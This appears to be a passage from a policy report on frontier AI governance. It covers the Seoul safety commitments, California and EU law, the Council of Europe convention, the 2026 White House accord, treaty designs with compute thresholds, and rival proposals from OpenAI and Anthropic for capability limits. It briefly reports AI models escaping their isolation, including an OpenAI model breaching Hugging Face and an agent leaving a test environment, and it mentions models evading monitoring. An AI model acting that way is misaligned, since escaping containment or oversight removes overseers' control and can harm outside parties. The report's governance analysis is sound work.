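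The argument about competitors has some force, because a developer that stops alone bears all the disadvantage and makes the world only slightly safer. But competition was just as evident in May 2024, and the Seoul text has no exception for it. The companies agreed to stop when that prospect was remote and changed their minds as it came closer. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among companies that had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, and its reviewers described a "moving goalpost". Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said they could support a pause, but only if all the main developers, in China as well as the United States, stop together on verifiable terms.

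California's law does little to stop companies from weakening their safety commitments. A company can be fined for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. It may also rewrite the framework, so long as it publishes its reasons. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law and kept its older policy as a separate, voluntary document, so the version that dropped the pause commitment was not the one it had filed under the law. The penalty also gives lawyers a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will", because a company can hardly violate a commitment that leaves the decision up to it. Nobody has shown that the law has had this effect, and xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks before Newsom signed it.

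### Did Seoul cause the laws?

GovAI writes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The companies' Seoul commitments, at least, cannot have caused the EU AI Act, because negotiators settled its text in December 2023 and EU ministers gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the commitments came out.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers that "international approaches" have identified. The phrase comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. The recital creates no duty, but courts and officials use recitals to interpret the articles that do, and the Code's drafters made loss of control one of the four systemic risks that every signer must assess. Governments had dropped the warning from their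 own declarations by 2026, but it remains in the Act.

The Seoul commitments had a better chance of influencing the Code, whose drafting began a few months after the summit. Under Article 56 of the Act, officials must take "international approaches" into account in such codes. The Code's steps closely follow those in the Seoul commitments, including the framework, the thresholds and the decision whether to proceed.

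In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature says that developers have voluntarily adopted safety frameworks as good industry practice but report on them inconsistently. The legislature credits a panel of experts that Newsom convened after his veto and does not mention Seoul. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, argued that large developers had already promised most of what it would require.

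The rival explanation is that the same people shaped the promises and the laws. METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of tying safeguards to a model's measured capabilities in 2023, and Anthropic adopted it that September. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the scientific report that the summits commissioned, also co-chaired the Code. Wiener introduced SB 1047, which included mandatory safety protocols, three months before the Seoul summit. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would formalise what leading companies already did. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law while a bipartisan draft bill was circulating in Congress (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

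The idea of publishing a framework was older than the Seoul summit, and some of it would probably have become law anyway. The summit's likely contribution was to spread the practice. Three of the sixteen companies had a framework before the summit and ten had one afterwards, so legislators could describe publishing one as normal, and companies could not easily call it unworkable. This would also explain which promises became law. Legislators adopted what most companies were already doing, and they could not yet point to a company that had withheld a model under the Seoul clause.

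### A definition that travelled further

Copying is easier to prove in the definition of AI. The OECD adopted a non-binding Recommendation on AI in 2019, and all 38 members and eight other countries adhere to it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026). In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

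Wording from the OECD's definition of an AI system appears in Article 3 of the EU AI Act, and nearly the same wording appears in Article 2 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and in California's SB 53. Recital 12 of the Act confirms the OECD's influence, stating that the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. The EU also influenced the OECD, which revised its text in the last weeks of negotiations on the Act, partly to give EU legislators a definition they could use.

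The definition entered law easily because it imposes no duties. It sets what a law covers, so states could agree on it and then attach whatever duties they chose. A shared definition also spares companies from classifying their products differently for each market.

### The convention with an optional half

States negotiated the duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It commits parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and would be the first binding international treaty on AI.

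Early drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention treated public bodies and private companies alike. The United States, which took part as an observer, wanted the convention to cover only the public sector, and Britain and several other governments were sympathetic. The European Commission wanted companies included. Article 3 was the compromise. It requires parties to apply the convention's duties to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party must "address" the risks, but it can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures", and it must file a declaration stating its choice. National security activities are exempt.

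The convention therefore makes each state responsible for addressing companies' conduct but lets it choose how. The American negotiators had no vote in the Council, but they had the bargaining power of Underdal's pivotal parties because Europeans wanted the treaty to include the country where most large developers are based. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified the convention.

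No other signatory had ratified the convention by March 2026, when Golpayegani and colleagues counted 18 countries and the EU as signatories. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, to enter into force. Schwab and colleagues point out that its reach beyond Europe is uneven. Of the eleven countries from outside the Council that helped negotiate it, five were Latin American and none were African.

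The convention is shallow for the EU by Downs and colleagues' measure, because the Union intends to implement it through the AI Act, which it already had. It would add most in countries with no AI law, but governments there can choose the weaker option for companies.

### New Delhi and Washington

Companies have made two further sets of promises at the invitation of governments. In New Delhi in February 2026, thirteen developers promised to improve testing in neglected languages and to share anonymised data on how people use their models, but neither promise concerns severe risk.

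The Washington promises followed a summer of security incidents, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by an OpenAI model that had bypassed its isolation from the internet. On 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI, and all six signed a one-off accord. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), each signatory should have internal controls that track a model's dangerous capabilities and its alignment, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor to verify that they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

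| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 | Washington, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | 16 companies at first, later 20 | 13 companies | 6 companies |
| What they do | Publish a framework, set thresholds, hold back a model above them | Share usage data; test in more languages | Set up controls, a team, an auditor and a board committee |
| By when | 10 February 2025 for the framework | No date | No date |
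| Who checks | The public, from what companies publish | Nobody | An auditor that each company appoints |

The Washington accord improved on Seoul in one respect, by adding an outside auditor. Deutscher notes that several of the companies already followed some of the accord's practices. But keeping the promise would require Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to change, because they had almost nothing on outside audit or on a board committee for AI risk in the scores by Stelling and colleagues. However, the accord sets no thresholds and does not commit companies to holding back a model. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as designed even though no one has said what the controls must prevent.

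Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Companies will meet to write common standards, which could eventually give the auditors a benchmark. The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, agreed in August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government has not published the text, which has annoyed smaller developers.

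The accord might still become legally binding. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. But Duball writes that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's AI task force.

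## Proposals for a frontier AI agreement, set against earlier cases

The White House accord of September 2026 covers six American companies and sets no limit on what they may build. Researchers, and lately companies, have proposed agreements that would go further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the research proposals made since 2023. In most of these, governments would write the rules, whether all together, in a small group, or through a treaty whose duties start above a set threshold. Under OpenAI's November 2026 proposal, developers would agree on the limits.

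| Design | States it needs | Minimum duty | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal framework with later protocols | As many as possible | Accept general principles and join talks on protocols | A new institution, with details in the protocols |
| Small group that widens | The United States, with either its allies or China | Regulate large training runs at home | An international agency, backed by control of chip exports |
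| Conditional treaty | Every state where a developer can cross the threshold | Submit models above it to audits | A network of AI safety institutes |
| Developers' own limits | None | Stay below a shared limit until safeguards are shown to be sufficient | None proposed |

A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable models, so an agreement could work with few members. But the models change within months, and governments want them for their armies as well as their economies, so each state the agreement would need has strong reasons to refuse to join.

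### A framework that states fill in later

A framework convention is a treaty that begins with general obligations and a regular conference of its members, who add precise protocols later. Scholefield and colleagues summarise work by José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who recommend one for AI because a separate treaty on each problem would leave a patchwork of rules. A broad treaty could also combine safety with things poorer countries want, such as access to markets and a share of the benefits.

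Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues have proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges with nine possible protocols. Under their proposal, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues define these levels in words, so a protocol would have to set numerical thresholds.

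Villalobos and Maas concede that such a treaty could turn out too broad. They would list the protocols at the start, with a timetable for each, and specify in the same text how to verify compliance. Klein and Patrick doubt that any treaty is feasible soon, citing geopolitical rivalry and the "painstaking process" of negotiating and ratifying one, and would rather strengthen existing bodies. Guterres's request for a multilateral framework within a year is the closest that an official has come to Villalobos and Maas's design.

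The Convention on Biological Diversity is a natural model, since its built-in mandate led to a binding protocol on modified organisms, but that took eleven years. Based on figures in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. An AI protocol that took eleven years would arrive several generations of models too late.

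The two cases also differ in leverage. Importing countries could refuse modified seed at the port, which gave exporters a reason to negotiate. The nearest equivalent for AI is the supply of advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few other places, so most members of a universal framework would have no supply to withhold.

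### A small group that widens later

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would start with the states that have something to withhold. Companies would first notify their own governments of large training runs, and later submit risk assessments and accept audits of their data centres. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear plants, would then harmonise the national rules and monitor them. A Secure Chips Agreement would give other countries a reason to join, because only those with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. Its members would keep a registry of chips and audit them at random.

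Under Belfield's plan, the United States and its allies would train the largest models together in one project, and agreements with adversaries would come last. PauseAI, a campaign group, would instead begin with the United States and China, then bring in the EU.

Belfield admits that this could take years or decades. The plan assumes that better models will keep needing much more computation, and Belfield accepts that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms removed that need. In 2024 Belfield expected the AI summits to develop the agency's safeguards as an early step, but they had dropped the subject by the New Delhi summit. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board to secure global guardrails, which also counts against leaving China until the end.

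The Budapest Convention on cybercrime spread in roughly the way Belfield hopes. European governments wrote it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and others joined over time, while Russia stayed out and eventually got its rival treaty through the UN. China could respond to an American-led chip agreement in the same way, and it has already proposed its own international AI organisation.

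Members of the Budapest Convention gained from it at once, because it helped them catch criminals even if other countries stayed outside. Under a limit on training, members would instead have to give something up, and their disadvantage would grow with every strong competitor that did not join. Starting with the United States and China would remove most of that problem, but the two military rivals would have to believe each other's reports.

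### A treaty whose duties start at a threshold

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would exempt most AI development. Its duties would begin when the computation used to train a model passes a set number of arithmetic operations. Auditors would then examine the model and the developer's management and information security, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

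The threshold is set in computation because regulators can measure it before they know what a model can do. The steps below combine this proposal with Belfield's suggestions for monitoring and a procedure the EU already uses.

1. The developer estimates the total before training. One method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in use, and the time. In an invented example, 16,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, perform about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
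2. An auditor can check the estimate against the size of the model. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token, a word or piece of a word. A model with 300 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training text gives about 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, close to the first figure.
3. The developer declares that it has crossed the threshold, or will. Under the EU's AI Act it has two weeks to notify the Commission, which can also designate a model on its own initiative.
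4. The national authority looks for runs that nobody declared. It could compare chip sales with data centres' usage reports, or send coded challenges to random chips, since a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with a secret run.
5. The institutes carry out the audits and decide whether training may continue.

The developer and its national authority can calculate whether a model has crossed the threshold, without a diplomatic vote. The invented model is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below California's of 10<sup>26</sup>. Researchers disagree much more widely, and Scholefield and colleagues list proposals for an international threshold that range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>. One proposal would have the treaty's members review the figure at least once a year in Geneva, while Heim and Koessler suggest a review every couple of months.

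Training compute has become a weaker measure since these proposals appeared. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A treaty that borrowed California's threshold could therefore miss some of the strongest models. A lower threshold would cover them, but also many weaker models whose developers would then face audits for little benefit. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the computation that developers use after the main training run.

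The audits are a bigger difficulty. Britain's AI institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous skills is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. The institutes would have to rely on this kind of evidence to order a pause by a company that had perhaps spent billions of dollars. If they decided by consensus, the company's home government could block the order.

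The nearest earlier case is the inspection protocol for biological weapons that the United States rejected in 2001. The American objection that inspectors would never find violators has less force for AI. A secret germ laboratory fits in an ordinary building, but Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest AI training run could need about five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. An AI agreement is harder in another respect, because the parties to the biological weapons talks had all renounced the weapons and were arguing only about how to check. No major power has renounced powerful AI, and inspectors would need access to systems that governments regard as military assets.

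### Limits agreed by the developers

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed loosening limits on how far AI may exceed people as safety methods improve, and requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

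They suggest measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, which has tracked progress well while other tests have become too easy.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, but does not say where that threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. By the four questions, the proposal has an actor and an act but no date and no check. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, more bluntly calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully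 brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026).

OpenAI has some evidence of good faith. By its own account, the company stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September, both training and testing, after an agent had got out of a closed test environment, even though this hurt its competitive position. It argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

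#### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

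Loss does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Developers could also cheat cheaply. By changing how it trains, a company might make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker.

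Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Anthropic's reply that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

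Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to measure and easier to dispute, and a company would often be evaluating itself. Neither company has specified a number at which it would stop.

Altman and Brockman's idea resembles the promise that companies made in Seoul in 2024 not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain. Several of them later dropped or loosened their pledges to pause, citing competitors. A common limit might hold better, because companies could not cite competitors if everybody stopped at the same point. But a shared limit works only if the companies coordinate, which may be illegal in the United States, whereas each company could keep its Seoul promise alone by writing its own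 framework.

#### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement among rivals that makes their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

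The plaintiffs object to private companies replacing competition with what they call "collective restraint", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

The companies can reply that publicly approving of an essay is not a contract, and American courts require evidence of an actual agreement. A safety argument may help them less than expected. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defence that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

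Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them. In November, most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The dispute may already affect how companies describe their plans. For example, Kaplan writes that laboratories could "individually" use the measure and "each adopt" common limits.

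Governments could remove this obstacle by legislating, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, prefers that route for another reason, arguing that governments, not technology companies, must make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

### What governments have said

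| Government | Stated position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects global governance of AI; voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel | February 2026 |
| | Prefers a voluntary accord with its own companies | September 2026 |
| China | Proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai | July 2025 |
| | Voted for the UN panel | February 2026 |
| European Union | Signed the Council of Europe's binding AI convention | September 2024 |
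| | Its Commission president joined the Call for Control, which asks states to explore an international institution | September 2026 |
| Developing countries | The South Centre asked for financing and measurable progress on existing promises | July 2026 |
| | The Bridgetown meeting asked for investment in AI capacity, and many there wanted frontier AI kept under human control | November 2026 |

No government offers in these statements to accept an international limit on its own developers. China does support the UN, but an organisation for cooperation and a panel that writes reports would not restrict Chinese companies. The American position leaves more room for an agreement than its wording suggests. Washington rejects foreign authority over American companies but not its own, as it showed in June 2026 when it used export controls to stop a release. A treaty that each state enforced at home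 would fit that position better than an international agency would.

The EU already regulates frontier models by law and would give up little by accepting similar international duties. It also hosts few of the developers. Developing countries have no single position on binding rules, since Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control and India did not. Their common request is for access, and of the four designs, only Villalobos and Maas's framework puts it in the main text. Belfield's agency would also promote access, but its founders would decide who qualifies for chips.

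### Where a text could be agreed in 2027

| Meeting | When | What has been announced |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit, Geneva | 2027 | Switzerland will host |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, New York | May | A second report from the scientific panel beforehand; discussion only |
| UN General Assembly, New York | Session opening in September | A high-level review of the Global Digital Compact |
| G20 summit, Manchester | 27–28 November | A proposed Manchester Compact on human control of AI |

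Britain has announced the most. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Burnham outlined it on 30 November, the day OpenAI published its own proposal. The Paris Call covers all three subjects, so the compact would add something only if it included the dates and checks that the Paris text lacks.

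Two days later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting lets the G20's slowest member delay Britain's own law. Britain could instead require audits of companies on its own territory without anyone else's consent, and it would then have a working rule to offer at Manchester.

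The Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), citing *The Economist*, places the summit in 2027 in *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026). Britain hopes to use its AI institute's research to mediate between the United States and China, but Burnham admits that controls acceptable to both will not be easy to design. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, also reports American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

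Unlike the other meetings, the G20 brings together the leaders of the United States, China, the EU, India and Brazil in person, so they can trade AI against other subjects. It works by consensus and has no permanent secretariat, so the next host could drop the Compact, as France dropped the Seoul promise on thresholds. But consensus has not always given one member a veto. In Johannesburg in November 2025, the other members adopted a declaration while the United States stayed away. They could do so again in Manchester, but a text on frontier AI without the country that hosts most of the developers would have the same gap as the Paris Call.
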